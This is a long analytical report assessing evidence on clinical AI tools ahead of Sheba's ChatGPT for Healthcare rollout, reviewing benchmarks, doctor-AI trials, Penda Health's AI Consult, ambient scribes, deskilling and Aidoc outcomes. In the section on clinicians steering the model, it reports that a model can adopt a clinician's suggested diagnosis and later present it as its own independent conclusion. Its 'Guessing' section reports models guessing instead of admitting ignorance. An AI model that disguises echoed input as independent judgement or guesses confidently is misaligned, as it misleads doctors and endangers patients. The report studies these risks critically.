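In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared answers from 35 models with 142 recommendations from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention. Agreement varied between models, and they departed from the recommendations mainly by avoiding definite statements. Newer models agreed markedly more often, so results for models from 2025 probably understate what a current one can do. Some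 screening rules differ in Israel, however, so agreement with the American panel would not always be desirable there.

### Guessing

A doctor would want a model to admit when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on a broad range of topics. It is not a medical test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

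The 59% is how often the model guessed instead of replying "I don't know" on the questions it failed to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that were false. If a model got 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers and 16 replies of "I don't know". Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the facts right than GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's own tests of factual errors are more encouraging. In September the company reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol when replying to conversations in which users had flagged an error. Both findings can be true, because a model can make fewer mistakes overall and still guess too readily when it lacks the relevant information.

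ChatGPT for Healthcare searches for sources, so it should have less need to guess than a model working from memory. It could still guess when a search for a hospital protocol finds nothing.

### Doctors working with a model

A doctor using ChatGPT will reject some good answers and catch some bad ones, so the scores above don't measure how well the two perform together. To measure that, researchers randomly assign doctors to work with or without a model and compare their answers to the same cases. Random assignment means the two groups should differ only by chance in skill and enthusiasm for AI.

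The best-known early trials used GPT-4, now several generations old. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper about AI second opinions, summarises two of them, both by Goh and colleagues. In the first, doctors with GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did very well by itself. In the second, on decisions about patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone.

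Those results are a poor guide to how good today's models are, but the gap between a model's score and that of the doctors using it has persisted since GPT-4. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in the same paper, tested having the AI give either the first opinion or the second. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors and AI working together again had no automatic advantage over AI alone.

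If the model helps doctors whether they consult it before or after forming an opinion, a hospital could reasonably ask them to commit to an opinion first. This takes slightly longer, but it keeps doctors in practice and leaves a record of what they thought without help.

Wang and colleagues reviewed studies of this kind and found that, on average, doctors with a language model did better than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied with the model, the type of case and the study design. *AI Consilium* notes that the risks of bias and publication bias remain substantial. Publication bias occurs when disappointing results are less likely to be published in a journal, which makes the average look better than it should.

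Trials can also be too small to detect modest benefits. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a randomised trial in China whose designers calculated that they needed 35 doctors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference in diagnostic performance. With groups of that size, they would have had only about a one in seven chance of detecting a true benefit of 5 points, which many hospitals would welcome. The team also recruited doctors through links on social media, which probably attracted doctors already interested in AI.

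*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Its 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and with a language model, producing 736 pairs of answers. They were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with the model. Wrong answers fell from 215 to about 128.

This substantial improvement cannot be explained by differences in skill between two groups, because each physician's assisted answer was compared with their own unaided one. But if the physicians thought about each question twice, the second look might account for part of the gain.

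### When the advice is wrong

Average accuracy can rise even if doctors accept bad advice, as long as they accept more good advice. Researchers can measure automation bias directly by giving some doctors wrong advice on purpose.

In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, clinicians diagnosed written cases less accurately when they were given systematically biased AI recommendations. Visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the effect. The AI in that study interpreted chest X-rays, so the size of the effect may be different for a chatbot. A chatbot explains its answer with a fluent written argument, which doctors might find more persuasive than a highlighted patch on an image.

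ChatGPT for Healthcare's main help for a doctor who wants to catch mistakes is its citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, citations went with better decisions when the model was right and much worse ones when it was wrong. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer, which makes it possible to compare answers with and without a supporting source:

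| Situation | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

When the model was wrong but a source seemed to support it, physicians who had been right abandoned the correct answer about two-thirds of the time. In the enoxaparin case, the cited guideline was real, so opening it would have reassured the doctor even though the dose was wrong for her patient.

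The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because a physician who is already convinced by an answer may be quicker to judge that its source supports it. But the pattern should worry any hospital that treats citations as a sufficient safeguard.

These percentages also help to explain why a strong model need not make its user equally strong. Suppose a doctor would get 75 of 100 cases right alone, and the model 90. They are both right on 70 cases and both wrong on 5. On the other 25 they disagree, with the model right on 20 and the doctor on 5. If the doctor treats the model's advice as the physicians in the study did, the results look like this:

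| Who decides | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 75 |
| Doctor with the model, no supporting sources | 81 |
| Doctor with the model, supporting sources | 87 |
| Model alone | 90 |
| Doctor who always recognises the better answer | 95 |

With supporting sources, the doctor improves by 12 cases but still does slightly worse than the model because she rejects some good advice. The tool also leads her to get about three cases wrong that she would have got right by herself.

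The same habits do harm when the doctor is more accurate than the model. If the scores were reversed, with the doctor getting 90 right and the model 75, the model's advice with supporting sources would lower her score to about 81. This could happen to a specialist in her own narrow field, or wherever the model misreads a Hebrew protocol. Sheba would therefore learn more from results by department than from a hospital-wide average.

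Doctors can also reject good advice for understandable reasons. According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians were often sceptical because they could not see how the model had gathered the evidence for its conclusion. They had also seen it make serious mistakes. For a patient with acute kidney injury after heart failure, the model suggested a large infusion of fluid, which can overload a weak heart. Showing doctors more of the evidence might reduce this distrust, but judging by the figures on supporting sources, it could also make them more willing to accept an error.

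Doctors can also influence the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines simulated conversations in which a clinician gives the model a diagnosis or a proposed next step. The model can adopt the suggestion and later present it as though it had reached it independently. This may improve the answer if the clinician was right, but if she was wrong, her own mistake comes back to her looking like a second opinion. A doctor who wants an independent view should give the model the findings and withhold her own diagnosis until it has answered.

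### What written cases leave out

Much of the diagnostic work is done before a case is written up, when a doctor examines the patient, notices which symptoms matter and leaves out the rest. A doctor on a ward has to do this work herself, often with a patient who forgets to mention a drug or describes the pain differently each time. A model that solves the written case may not help a doctor who missed the finding on which the case depends.

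Doctors in a study also know that someone is checking their answers, and usually nobody interrupts them. A doctor on a night shift may have several patients waiting and a phone ringing, so studies may understate automation bias. But she can order a blood test, ask a colleague or look at the patient again in an hour, which a written case usually doesn't allow.

Test writers also tend to choose interesting or difficult cases, while much of the work on a ward is routine. The models may well have lower error rates on routine questions, but clinicians ask far more of these and are probably less alert when they read the answers.

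Scores on written cases don't measure what happens to patients, which can also depend on whether a pharmacist catches a wrong dose or how long a patient waits for treatment. An afternoon of written cases also can't show whether doctors become more trusting after six months of good answers, or whether they lose skills. To study these effects, researchers have to follow clinicians at work, as they did in the Penda Health clinics.

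Written cases remain useful for finding problems before the product reaches patients, especially if local clinicians write them. For example, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases from a local collection of more than 5,000. Panels of physicians rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. They judged accuracy, safety and whether the advice suited the local setting, which a test written in another country could easily miss.

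Sheba, whose researchers have already tested ChatGPT-4, could run similar tests on written cases from its own departments, in Hebrew and Arabic as well as English. It could also put deliberate errors in some of the model's answers and see how many its doctors catch. No patient's treatment would depend on the results, and the hospital would learn which mistakes its staff tend to miss before they reached a patient.

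## Results from hospitals and clinics that already use such tools

Studies of clinicians using AI in daily care are more useful than tests on written cases, which can't show whether patients recover. As of early December 2026, no hospital appears to have published a controlled study of ChatGPT for Healthcare. The closest available evidence comes from studies of other tools, including some that read images and work quite differently from a language model.

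| Place | What the tool does | Technology | Basis of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda Health, Kenya | Checks clinicians' notes during visits | Language model | Random assignment of clinicians |
| Boston Children's Hospital | Answers staff's questions | Language model | Usage logs and surveys |
| Stanford emergency department | Drafts notes from conversations | Language model | Visits with and without the tool, as doctors chose |
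| Ichilov, Tel Aviv | Supports work on the wards | Probably a language model | Before and after |
| Colonoscopy centres, Poland | Marks growths on live video | Imaging software | Before and after |
| Hadassah, Jerusalem | Flags findings on scans | Imaging software | One patient's case and the hospital's own observations |

### Penda Health's assistant

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built its assistant, AI Consult, into its electronic health record. The software sends visit notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

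The first version, introduced in February 2024, commented on a case only when a clinician pressed a button, which makes it the version most like ChatGPT for Healthcare. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the visits and contained a hallucination in 3.4%. In one case, the model read "FGC", shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. Hebrew abbreviations could cause similar mistakes at Sheba.

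The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of these (58%). Clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of all visits, so they seem to have adopted harmful advice more readily than other advice. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients. The clinicians' original notes had raised safety concerns in 37% of visits. The tool's advice removed or reduced a risk in those notes in 118 visits, which was only a small part of the problem.

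Many clinicians never pressed the button, so in January 2025 Penda made AI Consult run in the background. Whenever a clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model reviews everything entered so far and returns a colour, in under three seconds on average. Green means no concern. Yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still keep her plan.

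Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, gives an example from Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold, but the tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

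### The 2025 comparison at Penda

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software recorded its alerts without showing them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups over almost 40,000 visits. Its main results cover visits from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

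To count errors, the researchers had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, review the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Visits with the tool per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
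| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Strict marking may partly explain such high rates, but they also mean there were many errors for the tool to correct. Sheba's specialists presumably make fewer such errors, so the same percentage reduction would help fewer patients there.

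The physicians judged only what clinicians wrote down, which is a serious weakness. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study, because the tool prompted them for missing details. Some of the 32% improvement in history-taking may therefore reflect better records of questions clinicians would have asked anyway. The problem is smaller for treatment, since the notes list the drugs the clinician prescribed. Two physicians reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but that should not favour either group.

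Getting clinicians to use the advice took a lot of work. During the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance, and clinicians left many red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed a strong clinician in each clinic to coach colleagues, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group that couldn't see the alerts. Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it.

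Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 40% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere is also a doubtful measure of how good their care was. Patients were less likely to do so if their clinician had given them inappropriate drugs, perhaps because they wanted those drugs.

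OpenAI cited this study in January as evidence from live use. It also paid for the study, selected the physicians who marked the notes, and took part in the analysis and writing. Random assignment and blind marking limit how much its involvement could have influenced the results, but an independently funded trial was clearly desirable.

### The randomised trial

That trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first comparison ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

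The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. A treatment failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a life-threatening event. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases were failures, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with no effect.

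The raw counts and the adjusted estimate point in opposite directions, most likely because the balance between the two groups differed from clinic to clinic. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the AI tool, the raw counts will make the AI group look worse than it should.

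The NPR story on Michigan Public's site gave the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure, but a reader could easily conclude from that figure that fewer did. A fairer summary is that the trial found no benefit to patients but could not rule out a small one. The researchers had planned for failures to halve, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from comments on a clinician's notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

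NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) emphasised a more favourable result. Physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and notes from clinicians with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for both diagnosis and treatment plan. But when the researchers counted particular decisions, they found little sign of better care. Feverish patients were no more likely to get the right antibiotic treatment, and adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure were no more likely to start treatment. This makes it more likely that some of the improvement was only in the notes, not in the care patients received.

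The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians considered the clinician's choice justified 28% of the time, so clinicians' response to the advice was a bigger problem than the advice.

The trial may understate what the tool can do, because its organisers added no incentives for clinicians to use the advice, and some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier rollout and may have kept good habits from it. But a hospital should expect these conditions if it installs a tool and leaves staff to use it as they like. The tool cost about 4 cents a patient, and average spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. None of the 33 serious adverse events,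 including six deaths, appeared to result from the tool, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

Sheba will have much stronger models than GPT-4o, so the advice should be better. Its doctors also have more training than Penda's clinical officers and have colleagues to consult, so there is less for the advice to correct. AI Consult reviews every visit without waiting for a question, so its red alert would reach even a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis and has no reason to open ChatGPT. Sheba could build a similar checker through OpenAI's API, but it has not announced one.

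### Results from American hospitals

In a customer success story, OpenAI (2026) reports that AdventHealth, which uses ChatGPT for Healthcare, reduced time spent on administrative tasks by 80%. OpenAI does not say which tasks these were, how many people did them or how the time was measured. Robert Purinton, AdventHealth's chief AI officer, gives a hypothetical example of a ten-minute task that takes two minutes, which is also an 80% reduction. He also says that AdventHealth prefers to measure time from timestamps in the health record. If AdventHealth published those measurements, they would be much better evidence than the 80% figure.

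OpenAI's *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026) credits AI at that hospital with saving 60,000 hours and diagnosing more than 40 rare conditions that had gone unexplained. Neither figure measures what ChatGPT for Healthcare does for an ordinary doctor. The reported time savings come from more than 50 automations in the hospital's operations, and the diagnoses come from a system the hospital developed to combine patients' genetic data with the medical literature.

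Boston Children's has published a more careful study of the chatbot it built before ChatGPT for Healthcare existed. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chatbot's use from December 2023 to January 2025. The chatbot ran on OpenAI models such as GPT-4 but could not search the internet, and each user had a monthly limit.

| Group at Boston Children's | People |
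|---|---|
| Employees who could request access | about 15,800 |
| Requested access | 2,149 |
| Used the chatbot at least once | 1,134 |
| Had access for six months or more and used it in at least three of them | 461 |

The most active fifth of users accounted for 69% of the text the chatbot processed. Among people who never started using it or soon stopped, 51% said they had not had time to explore it, and only 6% said they needed better answers. These results suggest that a hospital gains more from training staff and setting aside time for them to learn the tool than from a slightly better model.

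The researchers also asked the 461 regular users how much more productive the chatbot made them. The 92 who replied estimated a 30% gain on average. People who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it, and few can judge their own productivity accurately. The researchers describe the result as perceived effort, not measured output.

Use of the chatbot may have grown since. In January 2026 the hospital told Becker's Hospital Review that more than 30% of employees used its customised ChatGPT. It planned to judge ChatGPT for Healthcare by staff use and return on investment, with a focus on hours saved. These measures suit a financial assessment but would not detect errors such as a wrong dose.

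Most of the other American evidence describes how staff use these tools. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (*Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, 2026) surveyed clinicians in a two-month pilot at the Mayo Clinic. The median respondent entered two prompts per workday at the start and 1.5 at the end, though only 17 people answered the later survey. Non-clinical staff at another academic medical center used a chat tool mainly for emails and documents, according to *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center*, which covers 30,503 conversations.

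*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a tool closer to ChatGPT connected to patients' records. A health system gave its clinicians a language model that searches and summarises charts. The researchers followed its use for only 29 days after it became available across the whole system, and did not establish any effect on safety or quality.

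### Time saved by ambient AI

Ambient AI has better evidence on time, because health record systems log how long doctors spend writing notes. Sheba uses its own ambient system, SmartER, in its emergency department, so a study from Stanford's emergency department is particularly relevant.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) covers 10,344 visits to 100 physicians between February 2025 and March 2026. The physicians decided for each patient whether to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot on their phones. When they used it, they spent 72.6 seconds (about 28%) less time documenting a visit during their shift, after adjustment for the physician and for the patient's age, urgency, number of diagnoses and treatment area.

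According to the researchers, this amounts to 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift if a physician uses the tool for all 20 patients. Physicians used it in only 18% of visits, so the average saving is a little over four minutes a shift. They also spent nine seconds more per visit on notes after the shift, which offsets a small part of the saving.

Physicians chose when to use the tool and used it more for younger, less urgent patients and for video consultations. They may also have picked simpler cases in ways the data do not capture. To check for this, the researchers looked at tasks the tool should not affect, such as entering orders, and found mostly no difference, which is good evidence against a large bias.

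Another of their checks is less convincing. They randomly shuffled the "used" and "not used" labels within each physician's visits, and the apparent saving vanished. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the saving would also have vanished if physicians had reserved the tool for their easiest patients, because shuffling breaks the link between easy patients and use of the tool.

According to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, a larger study in *JAMA* also linked AI scribes to small reductions in documentation time, as well as half an extra patient visit per week. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said that savings of this size probably don't fully explain the lower burnout that earlier studies had linked to scribes. Doctors may also value being able to look at the patient instead of the screen.

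### Shorter stays at Ichilov and shorter waits at Rambam

Liat Nadai Arad told the November health conference that average stays in the internal medicine departments at Ichilov, an Israeli hospital, were six to ten hours shorter half a year after it installed a clinical AI system. According to ynet, she said that the size of the change surprised even the hospital, and that measurement is very complex because so many things vary.

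If the system caused the change, the six hours saved per patient would free 250 bed-days for every thousand patients, which would be valuable in a country with far fewer beds than the OECD average. Faster paperwork is a plausible cause, because patients who are medically ready to leave often have to wait for a discharge letter.

But a before-and-after comparison credits the system with everything else that changed in the meantime:

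- The season may have changed. Internal medicine wards fill with older patients with flu and pneumonia in winter, so a comparison of winter with the following summer could show shorter stays without any AI.
- The hospital may have hired staff, opened beds elsewhere or started other efforts to send patients home earlier in the day.
- The mix of patients may have changed. In Israel, war can also disrupt admissions at short notice.
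- If the hospital bought the system after an unusually bad period, stays would probably have returned to normal by themselves.

A comparison with similar wards that did not yet have the system would account for much of this, since flu and war affect both groups. Nadai Arad mentioned no such wards and did not say whether Ichilov had compared the same months in different years. She also gave no readmission figures. A shorter stay is an improvement only if patients were ready to go home, and some who leave too early come back within days.

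Rambam hospital in Haifa credits its Shaked system with shorter waits. Waiting times are even easier to misread than length of stay, because they can fall quickly when fewer patients arrive or the hospital adds a doctor to a shift. A hospital can also shorten the wait for a first examination without shortening the whole visit. To support its claim, Rambam would need to show how waits changed over the same period in places without Shaked.

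### Loss of skill

At the same conference, Avi Tsur of Sheba described deskilling as dramatic and cited a study in which experts became about 20% worse at finding certain abnormalities after getting used to AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reported the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.

The study took place at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths on live colonoscopy video. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% after. The drop is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, which matches Tsur's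 figure.

This is worrying because doctors remove adenomas to prevent cancer, and because the loss appeared within months among specialists with long experience. But the study is a before-and-after comparison, with some of the same weaknesses as Ichilov's. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the later period, and the design can't separate these explanations from a loss of skill.

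The finding concerns imaging software and a visual skill. Doctors who get used to software that draws a box around each growth may search the rest of the screen less carefully. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a patient's memory loss uses other skills. She may lose those more slowly, or not at all if she reads the explanation and learns from it.

Penda's 2025 comparison offers some evidence of learning. Among clinicians who could see the alerts, the share of visits in which the model's first response to at least one part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%. It stayed at 45–50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues concluded that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out, though some may only have learned what to write to avoid an alert. The researchers did not test directly for deskilling by taking the tool away afterwards to see how the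 clinicians managed without it. In their report on the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues cited the colonoscopy study as a reason to investigate which designs build or erode skills.

Not every lost skill matters. Tsur gave the example of medical students, who once had to write diagnoses in capital letters at the top of the page, which computers now do for them. The skills to protect are those a doctor needs when the software is wrong or unavailable.

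### False alarms and inexperienced doctors at Hadassah

Jacob Sosna, head of imaging at Hadassah, told the conference that the hospital runs about 100,000 AI analyses of scans a month for some 30,000 patients, and that the software marks about 10% of examinations positive. The software can move a scan with a massive brain bleed to the top of the list, so the radiologist sees it sooner. But at this volume even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If the software flags 3,000 examinations a month and 1% of those flags are wrong, 30 patients a month receive a false alarm.

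One such patient, a woman who saw a false aneurysm alert in Hadassah's patient portal, believed she was on her way to a procedure on the blood vessels of her brain, according to ynet. Draft summaries written by a language model could cause similar distress if a hospital released them to patients before a doctor had read them.

Sosna also said that first-year residents at Hadassah tend to trust the computer more and themselves less, and therefore make more mistakes. They can recognise when the algorithm is wrong only in their second and third years. This fits the trials of automation bias on written cases, but Sosna gave no numbers, and first-year residents would make more mistakes than their seniors even without software. To isolate the effect of the AI, Hadassah would have to compare residents in the same year reading scans with and without it.

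Hadassah tells its doctors to interpret scans themselves before they look at the AI's result. With imaging software, a hospital can enforce this by hiding the AI's result until the doctor has entered a reading. This is harder with ChatGPT, because a resident can ask for a diagnosis before examining the patient without the hospital knowing.

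## Sheba's own AI systems, studies and plan for measuring the rollout

Sheba had been using AI in patient care for about eight years when it announced the OpenAI deployment. It has published far fewer results than announcements:

| System or agreement | What it is meant to do | Published effect on Sheba's patients or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Aidoc, 2018 | Alert radiologists to urgent findings on scans | Deaths and disability before and after its introduction |
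| Project K | Interview emergency patients, suggest tests, flag urgent cases | None apparent |
| SmartER, February 2026 | Summarise records and draft notes in the emergency department | None apparent |
| Hippocratic AI, 2025 | Talk to patients during intake and triage | None apparent |
| NVIDIA and Mount Sinai, 2025 | Build an AI model of the human genome | None apparent, but this is laboratory research |

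### Aidoc and bleeding in the brain

Aidoc, a company in Tel Aviv, makes software that looks for dangerous findings on medical images. Sheba was the first hospital in Israel to use it, according to Aidoc. The hospital's emergency department introduced the version that detects bleeding inside the skull between February and September 2018.

Until then, radiologists had read head scans in the order they arrived. Now every relevant scan also goes to the software, which alerts the radiologist when it detects a possible bleed. The radiologist can then read that scan ahead of others. Unlike ChatGPT for Healthcare, the software doesn't need anyone to ask it a question.

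*The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* (Kotovich, Twig and colleagues, 2023) compared 289 patients who came to Sheba with a bleed in 2017 with 298 who came in 2019. It reported that the share who died within 30 days fell from 27.7% to 17.5%, and the share who died within 120 days fell from 31.8% to 21.7%. The 2019 patients were also slightly less disabled at discharge, averaging 2.8 instead of 3.2 on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

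A drop of ten percentage points in deaths is remarkable for software that reorders a queue, and the true drop appears to have been smaller, judging by the paper's own numbers. The researchers excluded patients who died after 30 days from the 30-day figures, which removed 61 patients from the 2017 group but only 23 from the 2019 group. The difference is most likely because the researchers collected data until May 2020, which gave them about two more years to record deaths in the 2017 group.

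All of those patients were alive on day 30, so they belong among the survivors. Putting them back changes the results considerably:

| Deaths | 2017, before Aidoc | 2019, with Aidoc | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days, as published | 27.7% | 17.5% | 10.2 points |
| Within 30 days, all patients | 63 of 289 (21.8%) | 48 of 298 (16.1%) | 5.7 points |
| Within 120 days, as published | 31.8% | 21.7% | 10.1 points |
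| Within 120 days, all patients | 77 of 289 (26.6%) | 63 of 298 (21.1%) | 5.5 points |

When everyone is included, neither difference is statistically significant on a simple test. The researchers also adjusted for differences between the two groups, but those calculations probably used the same reduced numbers. A fall of five or six points would still be valuable if it were real.

The evidence that Aidoc caused it is mixed. If the software saves lives by getting scans read sooner, the time to a finished reading should have dropped sharply, but it fell by only about 13%, which could be due to chance. A few very urgent patients might have had much faster readings without changing the average much, but the paper doesn't show this.

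The patients with bleeds also differed, with 42% taking drugs that reduce clotting in 2017 and 29% in 2019. These drugs can make a bleed harder to stop. Most of the improvement was among patients who took them. Their published 30-day death rate fell from 36.5% to about 17%, while the fall among other patients was small enough to be chance. Kotovich and colleagues plausibly suggest that people on these drugs gain most from early treatment, but by 2019 doctors may also have been prescribing safer ones or getting better at reversing their effects.

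The study's best feature is its comparison with patients who came to the same emergency department with a heart attack or a stroke caused by a blocked artery. Aidoc's software did not analyse their cases, and their death rates did not fall. A general improvement at Sheba is therefore unlikely to explain the study's result, but a change that affected only the treatment of brain bleeds could.

Sheba's publicity piece *Improving Care and Safety with AI at Sheba* goes further than this study, crediting Aidoc with better patient outcomes but giving no figures. It also describes the software as developed at ARC, although the software was running in Sheba's emergency department in 2018, before ARC opened in 2019.

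### Project K

Project K is Sheba's attempt to use AI in the emergency department from the moment a patient arrives. An avatar on a screen conducts the intake interview. The system collects the patient's medical history, recommends tests, summarises the case for the doctor and flags people who may need urgent care. Sheba built it with Microsoft Israel and the consulting firm KPMG, according to Sheba Medical Center's *Project K*, and it includes imaging tools from Aidoc, Lunit and AISAP.

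It is hard to tell how much of this is in daily use. When Sheba launched its AI Center, IBTimes UK reported that Project K was already in a pilot phase. HIT Consultant, an American trade site, described the system in the future tense, while CTech, Calcalist's English-language site, used the present. On Sheba's page, Eyal Zimlichman describes real patients going through a "fully automated ER process", but according to the same page, AI takes over only part of the administrative and clinical work.

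According to the page, patients will also get shorter waits and more accurate diagnoses, but it gives no waiting times or error rates. It also doesn't say how many patients the avatar has interviewed, or what happens when someone is too ill or confused to answer it. With those numbers, Project K would be useful preparation for the OpenAI rollout, because the same emergency department would learn what staff do with an AI system's suggestions.

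Sheba has built at least one simpler tool with Microsoft, an AI agent called "Betty". It answers common questions in the emergency department and keeps a structured record of the conversation, CTech reported.

### SmartER

SmartER, the ambient AI system in the emergency department, has a narrower purpose, which makes it easier to evaluate. ARC launched it in February 2026 with ScribeMD, a company that supplies the technology for listening to consultations. It works in three stages, according to Pennic (2026), in *ARC Launches SmartER Ambient AI Platform at Sheba Medical Center Emergency Department*:

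- Before the doctor enters the room, SmartER combines the reason for the visit, the nurse's notes, the medical history and earlier test results into one overview.
- During the consultation, it transcribes the conversation and arranges what it hears into a medical note.
- At discharge, it drafts a summary for the doctor to review.

The overview may be the most valuable part, since emergency doctors often see patients they know nothing about. A mistake in it could also do the most harm. A doctor can check a consultation note against her own memory, but if the overview leaves out an allergy, she may not think to ask about it.

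Sheba Medical Center's *Sheba's AI Center* says SmartER saves hours per physician shift. That would be far more than the 24 minutes per eight-hour shift that Stanford's emergency physicians could expect to save by using their ambient tool for every patient. SmartER does more than Stanford's tool, so it could save more time, but Sheba has published no measurements to support the claim. Sheba could check it easily, because its record system presumably logs when doctors open and finish their notes.

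The two 2025 agreements provide even less evidence about results. Hippocratic AI, an American company, announced that its conversational agents would take on non-diagnostic work with Sheba's patients, starting with triage and intake, first in English and later in Hebrew. The company reported high satisfaction with millions of earlier calls, but those calls came from its other customers. The three-year project with NVIDIA and Mount Sinai applies language model technology to DNA, especially the 98% of the genome whose function scientists understand poorly. The project may eventually help diagnose disease, but it won't test whether a chatbot helps doctors on a ward.

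### GPT-4 and 32 walk-in patients

Sheba's researchers were testing OpenAI's models in the emergency department more than two years before the hospital signed its agreement with the company. These studies used GPT-4, so they are useful mainly as history and as examples of what such studies can miss.

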